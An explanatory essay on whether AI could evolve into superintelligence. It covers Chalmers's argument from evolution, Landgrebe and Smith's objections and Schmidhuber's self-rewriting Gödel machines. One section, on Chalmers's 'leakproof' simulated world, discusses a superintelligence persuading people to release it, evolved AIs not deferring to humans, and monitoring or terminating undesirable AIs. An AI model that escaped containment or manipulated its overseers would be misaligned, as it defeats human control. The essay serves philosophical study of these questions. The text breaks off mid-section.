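# Could artificial intelligence evolve into superintelligence? The case from biological evolution and the objection that machines lack drive and environment

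## The claim, its critics and the terms they use

Human intelligence arose through biological evolution, without anyone planning it. Over nearly four billion years, some organisms left more descendants than others, and one line of descendants came to use language and do mathematics. Could machine intelligence arise in the same way, through selection among programs or simulated creatures rather than by design? If so, would the process stop at the human level or go beyond it?

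The philosopher David Chalmers thinks this route to superintelligence is a real possibility. In *The Singularity* (2010), he reasoned that if evolution could produce human intelligence without forethought, people should be able to produce it much faster, and then go beyond it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has described what he calls Gödel machines, which improve themselves without further human design. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith disagree. In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), they argue that machines have no drive to survive, that we cannot supply the pressures under which intelligence arose, and that we cannot model evolution well enough to repeat it.

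Some of this dispute is about brains and computers, but a surprising amount of it is about what each side means by "evolution", "spontaneous" and "intelligence".

### What natural selection requires

Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when its members vary, pass on their traits, and leave different numbers of descendants because of those traits. Biologists call these three conditions (variation, heredity and differential reproduction) the Lewontin conditions, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) uses the same name. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) uses a textbook list of four, which counts reproduction separately, but the content is the same.

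The conditions do not include DNA, cells or life. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015), in *Digital Genesis*, conclude that Darwin's logic seems to apply to any system of entities that meet the three conditions. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* extends this logic to languages and legal systems, which people pass on by speaking, writing and teaching.

A small calculation shows how large an effect the conditions can have. Suppose a computer holds equal numbers of two types of program, A and B. In each round every B leaves one copy of itself, while one A in ten leaves two copies and the rest leave one, an average of 1.1. After one round the As outnumber the Bs by 1.1 to 1, which an observer could easily miss. Each further round multiplies this ratio by 1.1, so after *n* rounds it is 1.1ⁿ to 1, or about 2.6 to 1 after ten rounds, 11 to 1 after twenty-five and 117 to 1 after fifty. If the computer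 has room for only 1,000 programs and deletes the surplus at random, about 992 of them will be As after fifty rounds.

Removing any one of these conditions stops selection from changing the population's make-up from one round to the next. If every program is an A, the population grows but its make-up stays the same. If a coin toss decides whether each new copy is an A or a B, whatever its parent was, every round starts again at roughly half and half, and the As' extra copies are as likely to be Bs as As. If both types leave 1.1 copies, only chance can shift the balance between them.

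The example has two limits. First, once the As have won, selection has nothing left to work on. For evolution to continue, copying must occasionally introduce small errors, so that an A appears that leaves 1.2 copies, and later a variant that leaves even more. Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new and more complex forms instead of stalling. Second, the As need not be more intelligent than the Bs. They might copy faster because they are shorter. Selection favours intelligence only where intelligence helps its bearers leave descendants, and that depends on the evolutionary environment, meaning the surroundings, including competitors, that determine which variants leave descendants.

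### Selection on a computer

Artificial evolution, or simulated evolution, applies variation and selection to a population of programs or simulated creatures. Suppose an engineer wants a program that steers a simulated robot across a cluttered room. She starts with 200 programs, each a list of random numbers that determine how the robot responds to its sensors. The computer runs each program for a minute and scores it by how far the robot travels. Most robots spin on the spot or hit a wall, and a few wobble forward. The computer deletes the 160 lowest scorers and makes five copies of each of the remaining 40, changing a few numbers at random in each copy. These 200 copies form the next population, and the process repeats.

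The random changes supply variation, the copying supplies heredity, and the cut at 40 supplies differential reproduction. If the loop succeeds, the engineer has programs that cross the room using manoeuvres she never wrote and may not understand.

In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) identifies three components that an evolutionary algorithm needs. The first is an encoding, which links the thing that mutates (for example, a list of numbers) to the thing that behaves (for example, a robot), much as development links DNA to a body. The second is a fitness function, the score that determines which members of the population the computer copies. The third is a procedure for reproduction, which covers mutation and often crossover, the mixing of material from two parents. In most such systems, people fix all three in advance and only the population changes.

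A weather simulation produces no rain, but in simulated evolution the copying, errors and deletions actually happen inside the computer, even though the room and the robot are simulated. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) accordingly counts evolving digital systems as real instances of evolution. However, a process can be evolution in the full sense and still never produce anything as clever as a mouse.

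### Who or what does the selecting

The debate often runs together three cases that differ in what does the selecting.

In the wild, a hare that outruns foxes leaves more young than one that doesn't, without anyone choosing the faster hares. Programs that copy themselves and compete for a computer's memory can be selected in the same way, with no one scoring them. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, researchers mostly build such systems to study life and evolution, and seldom to make useful products.

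In breeding, a person chooses which animals may mate and can change her mind next season. Darwin introduced natural selection by analogy with this practice. *The Beginning and the End* notes that breeding works much faster than selection in the wild, and dogs are a clear example. But a breeder can only favour traits she notices and values.

People state their preference once in a written fitness function, and a computer applies it to every candidate, including thousands that nobody looks at. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* treats this as the digital counterpart of breeding, since human goals guide both. However, a breeder who gets a fast but vicious horse will notice and stop, while a fitness function that rewards programs for answering quickly will favour those that answer at once and wrongly until somebody rewrites it.

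A lineage can also move from one case to another. The paper *The Selfish Machine*, which relies on the comparison with domesticated animals, considers AI systems that might "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing as wild organisms do.

Evidence from one case does not carry over freely to the others. The one process known to have produced human intelligence had no chooser, and it was very slow. The engineer's loop is fast, but it has a chooser built in, and she has to be able to write down what she wants. When Landgrebe and Smith object that machines lack the drive to survive, meaning an organism's built-in tendency to keep itself alive and reproduce, the objection presses hardest on selection without a chooser. (A related term of theirs, "drivenness", is broader: a steady supply of energy keeps a driven system from settling into equilibrium. Storms and organisms are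 both driven in this sense, but Landgrebe and Smith hold that only in living things does drivenness lead to survival and reproduction.)

### What "spontaneous" can mean

Landgrebe and Smith ask whether we could create a system in which intelligence could "evolve spontaneously", a proposal they attribute to Chalmers. In his argument from evolution, Chalmers wrote more broadly of "evolving a population of AIs through variation and selection". The engineer's robots fit his description, but whether they fit "spontaneous" depends on how much human involvement the word allows.

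Landgrebe and Smith deny that we can engineer the *conditions* for a spontaneous evolution of intelligence, so in their usage evolution can be spontaneous even if people create the conditions for it. Read strictly, "spontaneous" would rule out any human contribution, and no machine could evolve spontaneously because somebody had to build the computer.

In his paper, Hannun arranges the options by how much the designer assumes. The option that assumes least is what he calls emergent evolution. The designer specifies a space of possible states and a rule for getting from one state to the next, something like an artificial chemistry, but includes no creatures and no rule for replication, so even self-copying has to arise by itself. In the next option, the designer seeds the system with things that already copy themselves and leaves the encoding, the scoring and the manner of reproduction free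 to evolve as well. The ordinary evolutionary algorithm of the robot example fixes all three. The option that assumes most is machine learning without evolution, where people choose the learning procedure and the system learns from data.

Hannun thinks each step involves a trade-off. With fewer assumptions, the designer is less likely to make a wrong one that blocks the way to intelligence, but the search will probably waste more computing on dull behaviour, and anything interesting becomes harder to recognise. He suspects the best balance is near the second step.

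As a working definition, intelligence evolves spontaneously when it arises in a population that nobody designed to be intelligent, even if people set up the conditions. Emergent evolution clearly qualifies. The robot engineer is harder to classify, and an engineer whose fitness function rewards solving reasoning puzzles is harder still. She wants intelligence and selects for it, but she has no idea how to build it and does not try, so she could reasonably fall on either side of the line. Chalmers does not need to decide, because his conclusion concerns only whether there will be human-level AI, however people produce it. Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion explicitly covers spontaneous evolution, so readers have to check whether each of their objections also applies to the engineer who selects for puzzle-solving.

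### One machine rewriting itself

Evolution changes populations. In the example, no individual robot improves; the bad ones disappear and the slightly better ones leave copies. A machine that rewrites its own code can improve without competitors or descendants, and there may be only one such machine. It can also assess a change before making it, whereas evolution removes bad changes only after they occur.

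Chalmers notes the difference in a footnote. He allows that evolution might count as indirect self-improvement, because less intelligent creatures give rise to more intelligent ones over generations. But when he writes of one system "creating" a better one, he means something more direct, and he cites Schmidhuber's Gödel machines as a theoretical example of self-improvement starting below the human level. The two processes can combine, for instance in a population of programs that each rewrite themselves, but an argument that works against one may not work against the other.

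An animal learns within its lifetime, while its species evolves over many lifetimes. Hannun applies the same distinction to AI research, and in 2021 he classed most of it as learning. Training a neural network adjusts the numbers inside a single system and requires no population.

### How intelligent is intelligent?

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI", or human-level AI, is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is far above the most intelligent human, and as a rough gauge he suggests a gap at least as large as the one between that person and a mouse. A machine that merely thinks faster does not move up a level, because he treats speed and intelligence as separate.

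He also stipulates that, for his argument, intelligence is a matter of behaviour. A machine whose outputs are those of a brilliant physicist counts as intelligent, whether or not it is conscious or understands anything. For most of the argument, he assumes that systems can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. He knows that many people reject this assumption, so he also offers them a version based on particular abilities, such as skill at programming.

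Landgrebe and Smith's 2021 paper uses a different standard, taken from Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of robotics, who wanted machines that could move about in a changing environment and sense it well enough to stay alive and reproduce. An ant meets this standard, but a program that proves theorems on a server does not, because it does not move through an open environment or keep itself alive. Landgrebe and Smith consider the standard very weak and infer that if machines cannot reach even the level of an ant, they cannot reach human-level intelligence either.

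That inference assumes that higher forms of intelligence depend on lower ones. The assumption holds well enough for animals, whose reasoning evolved late and rests on older abilities to move and perceive. Whether it holds for machines is an open question, and on Chalmers's definition a system could produce superhuman outputs while being very bad at colonising a house. The two sides could therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith's later book narrows the gap by taking as its target a machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do.

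### How the debate developed

The idea of evolving machines is almost as old as Darwin's theory. Taylor and Dorin, in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace it to Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, who suggested in an 1863 newspaper letter that people were creating their own successors. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, imagined a machine that could make others like itself with slight accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and stay active longest, and natural selection, which in his words "involves only purely mechanical agencies", would then operate fully. Marshall had described inheritance, variation and selection, the three conditions for evolution, eighty years before there were computers to test them on.

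The present exchange began much later, with a talk Chalmers gave at the Singularity Summit in New York in 2009 and the paper he published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* the following year. The paper drew a symposium of 26 contributions, and Chalmers responded to them in *The Singularity: A Reply*.

Landgrebe and Smith posted their preprint in 2021. Most of it argues that nobody can engineer an intelligent agent, and only a short coda considers whether one might evolve. Their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022), followed in August 2022. In it they claim that human-level AI is mathematically impossible because it would require a predictive model of the human brain and nervous system. These form a complex system, one whose elements and interactions change over time and with context, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that no such system can be modelled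 predictively. The ninth chapter has a section on "brain emulation and machine evolution", where they accuse Chalmers of a false equivalence between evolution and human activity, according to Hawley's sympathetic review, *The Robots Are Coming* (2022). Simon (2023), reviewing the book for a philosophy journal, agreed that good approximations of complex systems can take a great deal of resources but doubted that they are unavailable in principle.

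A second edition of the book came out in 2025, and Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restated their case that October in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They answer two replies that have gained support since the book: that a computer can in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain, and that the rising test scores of language models show that general intelligence is on its way. They maintain that nobody can obtain the models that a machine would need, but they do not discuss machine evolution. Their case against the evolutionary route therefore still rests on the 2021 coda and the ninth chapter of the book.

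## Chalmers's argument from evolution to artificial intelligence

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers argues for superintelligence in three steps. There will be human-level AI; once there is, AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow; and after that, superintelligence will soon follow too. Evolution comes in at the start, as a reason to believe that there will be human-level AI at all. (His other reason, that we will be able to emulate the brain, is a separate argument.) It runs as follows:

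1. Human-level intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If evolution brought about intelligence of that level, we can produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, a deliberately wide margin. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one half.

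Anyone who accepts modern biology will accept the first premise, so the argument depends mostly on the second, which moves from what evolution did to what people can do. Chalmers supports it by pointing out that people have intelligence and forethought, which evolution lacked. The conclusion does not specify a method.

### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers moves from the bridging premise about what we *can* do to a conclusion about what *will* happen by assuming that people will do something if they are able to, want to enough and are in reasonably good circumstances. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war that wrecks the world's technology, a general loss of interest, or a ban. He thinks defeaters of motivation are the most likely. But when he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point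 military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try one, because it would only make it more likely that a foreign power created such systems first.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give a version of the argument in New York in November 2009. On his blog, Rationally Speaking, he complained that "absent defeaters" made the argument empty, because it then claimed only that something is true unless something proves it false. Chalmers's published definition of a defeater is narrower. A war that ended AI research would count as a defeater and leave the argument intact. But if research continued for a thousand years with ample money and failed because the problem was too hard, there would be no defeater, and the bridging premise would be false.

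In a footnote to the definition, Chalmers allows that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the ability was never there. This ambiguity matters especially for the evolutionary route. If evolving an intelligent program took more computing power than people could ever build, a defender could call the shortage a defeater and keep the premise. That would be a poor defence, because "we can produce AI" ought to mean that we can do it with the resources we will have.

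The philosopher Jesse Prinz, commenting on the paper, notes that with this qualification the argument makes superintelligence "likely, but not quite inevitable", and that its likelihood depends on how likely the defeaters are.

### "Mechanically and nonmiraculously"

Chalmers foresaw several objections to the bridging premise. Evolution might have needed help from a superintelligent being or another nonmechanical process, an enormously complex history that we could never duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He responded by rewording both premises to refer to evolution producing human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously".

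The rewording moves objections from the bridge premise to the first premise. A reader who believes that God steered evolution towards human beings could accept the original first premise and reject the bridge premise, since engineers cannot count on divine help. After the rewording, she has to reject the first premise instead. The bridge premise becomes easier to accept because it now applies only if evolution had no help of a kind that we lack. Chalmers also uses the reworded first premise to rule out extraordinary luck.

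But the reworded premise needs more support than the original did. It is well established that evolution produced human intelligence, but our existence does not show that it did so without extraordinary luck. As Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, every civilisation that evolved will find that evolution produced its ancestors, however rarely evolution produces intelligent life.

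The rewording does not answer the objection about a complex history. A history can be entirely mechanical, with no miracles or special luck, and still be too long and tangled for anyone to repeat. Chalmers rightly leaves these objectors off his list of people who will now deny the first premise, since they accept it. They still reject the step from evolution to artificial intelligence.

### If a blind process did it, can we?

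Plate tectonics raised the Himalayas without intelligence or foresight, yet nobody concludes that engineers will raise another such range within centuries. If a process without foresight did a job, the job does not require foresight. But foresight may not make up for everything else the process used, which for mountains was a great deal of energy and time.

Chalmers's argument therefore requires intelligence to be unlike a mountain range, and there is a decent case that it is. Mountains are hard to make because so much rock must be lifted. A human brain usually weighs less than 1.5 kilograms, and it is hard to make because its parts must be arranged in the right way. Finding a good arrangement requires search, and foresight helps with search. An engineer can drop a bad idea without building it, or take a part that worked in one design and try it in another.

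Supporters of the argument often use flight as an example. Shulman and Bostrom quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared machine intelligence to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people mastered it. People achieved it by design, in a tiny fraction of the time that evolution had taken. The Wright brothers tested wings in a wind tunnel and used a fixed wing for lift and a propeller for thrust, whereas a bird's wings provide both. However, a wing can be tested on its own, and nobody knows whether intelligence can be divided into parts that can be developed separately in the same way.

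The living cell is a less favourable comparison for the argument. Cells also arose without forethought, and biologists have had plenty of them to take apart. In 2010, the year of Chalmers's paper, a team led by the geneticist Craig Venter announced a bacterium that ran on a chemically synthesised genome. The team had copied nearly all of the sequence from an existing species and had to put the genome into a living bacterium to make it work. This was a remarkable feat, but still a long way from building a cell out of lifeless ingredients. The comparison does not refute the bridging premise, which allows for centuries, but it suggests that a natural example, even one we can dissect, tells us little about how long it will take to make our own.

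Shulman and Bostrom make the difficulty more precise by separating two arguments within Chalmers's. According to the "argument from problem difficulty", evolution's success is a sign that intelligence is not too hard to find, so engineers will probably find it too, by whatever method, as they did with flight. This argument needs an extra premise, that engineers are good enough to solve problems that blind evolution can solve, and the evidence for that has to come from somewhere other than evolution. A defender also can't be too optimistic about engineers, because anyone sure that they can solve even extremely hard problems already expects AI and learns nothing more from evolution's success.

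Their "argument from evolutionary algorithms" is about artificial evolution specifically. It depends on the premise that we will soon have computers fast enough to repeat natural selection's search on a human timescale. Whether that is true is a quantitative question, and confidence in clever engineers supports the premise only to the extent that they can make the search more efficient.

The wording of the bridging premise invites Landgrebe and Smith's charge of a false equivalence between evolution and human activity. Evolution happened to populations over billions of years and has no skills, but "If evolution did it, we can" makes it sound like a worker with less training than we have.

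Chalmers can reply that his argument does not require evolution and human design to be equivalent. He is optimistic because people, unlike evolution, can think ahead. In his 2012 response to commentators, he adds that nobody has to emulate the whole history of evolution. A process need only resemble that history in ending with an intelligent system, and it can get there by a quite different route.

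This answers the simple form of the charge, but a stronger form remains. If the processes differ, some of the differences favour evolution, which had an entire planet to work with and no deadline. Chalmers gives a reason to think that forethought counts for a lot, but he does not show that it outweighs these advantages.

Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, raised a related doubt in the symposium on the paper. As Chalmers summarises it, the evolution of intelligence may require too much complexity for artificial evolution to manage in the time allowed. Chalmers agrees in his reply that hundreds of millions of years of evolution leading to a brain certainly involve much more complexity than the brain itself, but he doubts that intelligence depended on all of it.

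Shulman and Bostrom offer some support for that doubt, observing that much of natural selection went into features an engineer can skip. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy. They also don't have to repeat the evolutionary contest between parasites and immune systems.

Beyond this, Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument. He would be surprised if intelligence depended on a level of complexity that we could not replicate within centuries, and he notes that artificial evolution already had "some strong accomplishments" in its first few decades. Those accomplishments are weak evidence, because artificial evolution does well where a quick test can score each candidate, as with a robot crossing a room. Such a test is much harder to write for general intelligence.

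### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Even if the argument succeeds, it only gets us to AI about as intelligent as an average person. To go further, Chalmers introduces the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, is not extendible in any obvious way, since doing it better would not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. Chalmers thinks artificial evolution probably is extendible, as are machine learning and direct programming. If an evolutionary process gave us human-level AI, we could soon improve the algorithm and keep the process going. If people first reached human-level AI by a method that was not extendible,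 he expects that the AI would help them find one that was.

For the engineer who evolves robot controllers, this might mean keeping 2,000 programs instead of 200, or running the loop for a month. Whether the programs improve also depends on her test. Once every robot crosses the room in the shortest possible time, all the programs score the same, and selection can no longer favor the better ones. Evolution could stall in the same way, at roughly the level of clever people, if the fitness function consists of puzzles that clever people can just about solve. Chalmers's definition of an extendible method includes improvement, so calling artificial evolution extendible assumes that someone can keep finding harder tests.

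Some tests have no such ceiling. A weak chess player who wants a strong chess program can play two programs against each other, keep the winner, make slightly altered copies of it and repeat. She doesn't need to understand the moves, because the rules of chess determine who won. The programs may come to beat her, and later everyone, and she will still be able to tell which of two is better. Recognising an improvement is often far easier than inventing one, so a process can produce something more intelligent than the person running it. Natural selection had no intelligent being guiding it, and it produced people from ancestors that had no minds. So there can be no general law that a maker must be at least as intelligent as what it makes.

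Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher who contributed to the symposium, objected that designing a system of greater than human intelligence would require complete knowledge of ourselves and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers answers that artificial evolution and machine learning could take a route quite different from that of human intelligence, and so would not need such knowledge. This answer is good as long as there is a reliable way to tell better candidates from worse. Such a test exists for chess, but not for scientific judgement or political skill, or at least not one that gives results in minutes.

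Chalmers adds that the process could in principle begin well below the human level, with a fairly stupid system that happened to be able to design slightly better successors. He made the same point in a 2009 talk, according to a live blog by the magazine The New Atlantis, whose writer objected that no AI program had yet been smart enough to create something smarter than itself. In his later paper, Chalmers writes that the clearest case of a system with this ability is the human one, through the AI that we are going to create, and that it is not obvious that less intelligent systems will have it.

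The last step, to superintelligence, no longer relies on evolution, because by then machines are designing other machines. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that intelligence can be measured on a scale where "10 per cent more" makes sense, and that superintelligence means 100 times the human level. If every machine can build one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation will exceed that level. But if the gains keep halving, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence will never exceed about 1.21 times its starting level.

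Drew McDermott, another AI researcher in the symposium, objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his logic is sound because his definitions require each gain to be at least a certain fixed size. He is right about the logic, but the premise that gains of that size will keep coming is still open to doubt. To support this premise, he had offered the example of Alan Turing, whose design ability he considered not far above the average person's, but who designed a computer where the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Chalmers thinks the success of his arguments may depend largely on this premise, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

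### The 2009 talk and the sealed world

Chalmers was more committed to evolution as a route to AI when he first presented these ideas, at the Singularity Summit in October 2009. *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood, 2009), a write-up of the talk from the next day, reports his verdicts on four ways of making AI that could keep improving. He called direct programming "really hard", brain emulation "not extendible" and learning "still hard", and said simulated evolution was "where my money is".

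Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) describes Chalmers's plan to put computer programs into a simulated environment and select the smartest, with human intelligence as proof that this can work. Once the programs were as smart as humans, they would create AI smarter than themselves inside their simulated world, and that AI would create still smarter AI, and so on.

According to Wood, Chalmers also argued that this was the safest route, because people could control the effects. The simulated world would be "leakproof". It would contain no "red pills" (which let people leave the simulated world in the film *The Matrix*) and receive no input from outside, and its makers would go slowly. We would watch the inhabitants, but they would learn nothing about us, since a superintelligence that knew how people think might persuade someone to let it out. The New Atlantis adds that we would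 monitor new intelligences as they appeared and terminate the undesirable ones.

The 2010 paper is more neutral about the route to AI. It lists artificial evolution as one possibility alongside emulation, machine learning and direct programming, and Chalmers expresses doubt only about direct programming. He is also less optimistic about safety. He argues that a perfectly sealed virtual world is impossible or at least pointless, because an AI is no use to us unless we can observe it, and whatever we observe has already affected us. He also thinks a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would. He still recommends virtual worlds for the early stages, since they would probably give us time to study AI systems before they could act on our world.

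That recommendation covers AI of any origin. Chalmers has become warier of evolution, because systems that evolved by maximising their own reproduction "are not especially likely to defer to other species such as ourselves". The safety he had claimed for simulated evolution came from sealing off the simulated world, and evolution made the systems inside it more dangerous. Given a choice, he would rather human-based AI came first, since we at least understand the imperfections of human values.

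Popular Science reports that Chalmers proposed adjusting the simulated world to favour pro-human traits and let anti-human ones die out. This conflicts with keeping the simulation sealed, because inhabitants who don't know that humans exist can't treat them well or badly. The makers could reward kindness among the inhabitants, but it might not extend to humans.

On Rationally Speaking, Pigliucci proposed unplugging the machines. Chalmers answers in the paper that if the inhabitants of a simulated world were conscious, switching it off would be a form of genocide. He suggests slowing the simulation down while people work on something else.

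Pigliucci also objected that the talk made a "blurred and confused mix" of natural selection, artificial selection, physical evolution and virtual evolution. The talk did mix kinds of selection, since picking out the smartest programs is artificial selection, while arranging a world in which hostile programs die out by themselves is closer to natural selection. This need not be a confusion, because farm animals are subject to both. The objection is stronger against Chalmers's inference from human evolution. He offered human intelligence as proof that his plan could work, but human intelligence evolved without anyone selecting for it, and his plan depends on someone doing the selecting.

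By 2012 Chalmers had ranked the evolutionary argument behind the one from brain emulation, because of the doubts about complexity and the possibility that we owe our existence to luck. This is less of a retreat than it looks from his bet about how people will eventually get to superintelligence, because someone can think that human evolution proves very little and still expect artificial evolution to be the method that works.

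## Schmidhuber's self-improving machines and their relation to evolution

Schmidhuber's best-known proposal, the Gödel machine, is a single computer that rewrites its own software once it has proved that the rewrite will be beneficial. People who argue against machine evolution sometimes name Schmidhuber alongside Chalmers, as if the two had proposed the same thing. Their proposals have a good deal in common, but the Gödel machine involves no population.

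Chalmers cites Gödel machines in a footnote, where he adds that nobody has implemented them and that there are large practical obstacles to using them as a path to AI. Schmidhuber replied in 2012 with a paper called "Philosophers and Futurists, Catch Up!"

### How a Gödel machine works

Schmidhuber (2003) begins *Gödel Machines* by criticising ordinary machine learning, in which people design a learning algorithm that can improve a system's behaviour but not itself. So further progress takes more human work. He wanted machines to do that work too, including checking that a new algorithm is better.

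A Gödel machine starts with a two-part program. One part interacts with the outside world and can use any existing method, even a mediocre one. The other part, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to the whole program, including itself.

The program also contains axioms, statements that the proof searcher may take as given. Some describe the hardware, such as what each instruction does to the computer's memory. Others describe the program's own initial code, without circularity, because a program can include a routine that prints all of its code. Environment axioms state what people know about the machine's surroundings. The goal is a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, taking into account the resources that computing uses.

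The proof searcher runs small programs that derive theorems from these axioms, and it pairs candidate rewrites with attempted proofs. It is looking for a theorem of one particular form: that carrying out this rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the program alone and continuing to search. Once it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, even the proof searcher. (The name honours the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.)

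There are infinitely many possible proof-writing programs, so the order of the search matters. Schmidhuber adapts a method from the mathematician Leonid Levin that gives each program a share of the time, with longer programs getting smaller shares. With two kinds of instruction, a program of ten instructions gets 1/1,024 of the time, and one of twenty gets about a millionth. The search will therefore find any fast proof method with a slowdown of at most a constant factor, roughly one divided by that method's share.

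But a constant factor can be enormous. If the shortest useful program had 100 instructions, the factor would be 2¹⁰⁰, and a computer running a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to take that many steps. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can rewrite its own searcher to remove such delays, provided it can prove that the rewrite helps. He ends the paper by asking which theorems people should supply as extra axioms to give the machine a head start.

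### Rewrites that pass and rewrites that fail

Suppose a Gödel machine earns one point for every list of names it sorts. It takes ten steps per list and has a million steps left, so without any changes it will sort 100,000 lists. Its searcher finds a rewrite that takes 1,000 steps to install and sorts a list in five steps, and derives from the hardware axioms that the new routine is always correct. Ignoring the steps spent searching, the machine would now sort 199,800 lists. The proof must also show that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. This is easy here because the rewrite leaves the searcher in place, so the machine can still adopt a better routine later. With the proof complete, the machine installs the rewrite.

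If installing the same routine took 600,000 steps, only 400,000 would remain, enough for 80,000 lists. The machine would keep its old routine.

A harder case is a routine that has sorted every list correctly in a million trials, but whose correctness depends on an unproved mathematical conjecture. A human programmer might well install it. The Gödel machine can do so only if it can prove, from its axioms and the results of those trials, that the expected gain is positive. Otherwise it cannot install the routine, even if the routine always sorts correctly.

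In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it should be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying at home, and it can settle the details on the way. In another example, the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible, so it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber calls such environments uninteresting, but they show that a Gödel machine, like an evolving population, becomes more intelligent only where intelligence is an advantage.

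### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is meant to remove the worry that a machine accepting one improvement at a time is likely to get stuck, like a hill walker who only steps upwards and ends up on a foothill. It states that whenever the machine rewrites itself because it has proved that switching now is better, doing so has higher utility than waiting for its proof searcher to produce an alternative. This is because "continuing to search" already includes every rewrite the searcher would find later. If one of those were worth waiting for, switching now would not be better, and the machine should not be able to prove that it is.

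The theorem assumes that people can write the goal as a formal utility function and that the axioms do not contradict one another. In practice the axioms also have to be true, since consistent axioms that misdescribe the computer could let the machine prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber partly allows for this by sketching a probabilistic version for hardware that makes errors.

The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve, since a machine that searches in vain until its time runs out also satisfies it. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine must ignore some improvements, and one with limited time must ignore many more. This does not worry Schmidhuber, who argues that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either".

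That seems too quick, because engineers adopt most improvements after trying them out, without proving anything. Schmidhuber could answer that reasoning from trials is a rough calculation of expected results, which a machine could do formally. (Asked whether humans are probabilistic Gödel machines, he says he doesn't know but thinks they had better be.) But someone would then have to write axioms that capture this kind of reasoning and still allow proofs short enough to find.

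### How this differs from evolution

A Gödel machine has no population, and Schmidhuber gives it a single life with no repeatable trials. If it used that whole life to test one way of behaving, it would have no time left to use the result, so proofs are meant to replace such tests.

Mutations arise whether or not they will help. A Gödel machine's searcher may consider any number of bad rewrites, but the machine never runs them, so no variants die. The only version that disappears is the one the machine replaces.

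The traits that help an organism leave descendants change as its competitors change, whereas a Gödel machine starts with a written goal. It can rewrite that goal, but only after proving that the change is better by the old goal's standard.

Such a machine can still have a reason to survive. Schmidhuber describes a robot that needs a litre of petrol an hour, dies if its tank runs dry or it falls off a cliff, and earns reward in proportion to its lifetime. It therefore has to look for fuel and avoid cliffs, but only because people defined its reward that way.

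Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis was about evolution. In *Gödel Machines*, he lists his early work on evolving programs among the forerunners, but he considers such methods theoretically weaker because they do not necessarily encourage provably optimal changes. He would use them to supply the Gödel machine's initial program. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he also treats evolution as a practical way to train recurrent neural networks, whose feedback connections let them remember earlier inputs. He reports that evolved networks solved tasks that had defeated traditional methods of learning from reward. However, ordinary training worked better than a partly evolutionary method on several problems that needed large networks.

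Critics can correctly say that Schmidhuber wants machines to improve themselves without further human design, but the Gödel machine is not a proposal for intelligence to evolve spontaneously. It does not need the pressures under which our ancestors became intelligent, so the objection that nobody can recreate them does not apply.

Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can model complex systems applies more directly to Schmidhuber's machine, since it reasons from axioms about its environment. Schmidhuber's defence is that these axioms can be very weak. For example, the machine might assume only that its environment follows some computable probability distribution. But weaker axioms allow fewer proofs, so a machine that assumes almost nothing about the world may never be able to justify changing itself.

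### Curiosity as a motive

People set the goal of a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's idea of artificial curiosity goes some way towards giving a machine interests of its own. In *New Millennium AI* he describes a robot with a predictor, which forecasts what the robot will observe, and a learner, which chooses its actions. The learner earns reward whenever the predictor improves, as measured on everything the robot has observed so far.

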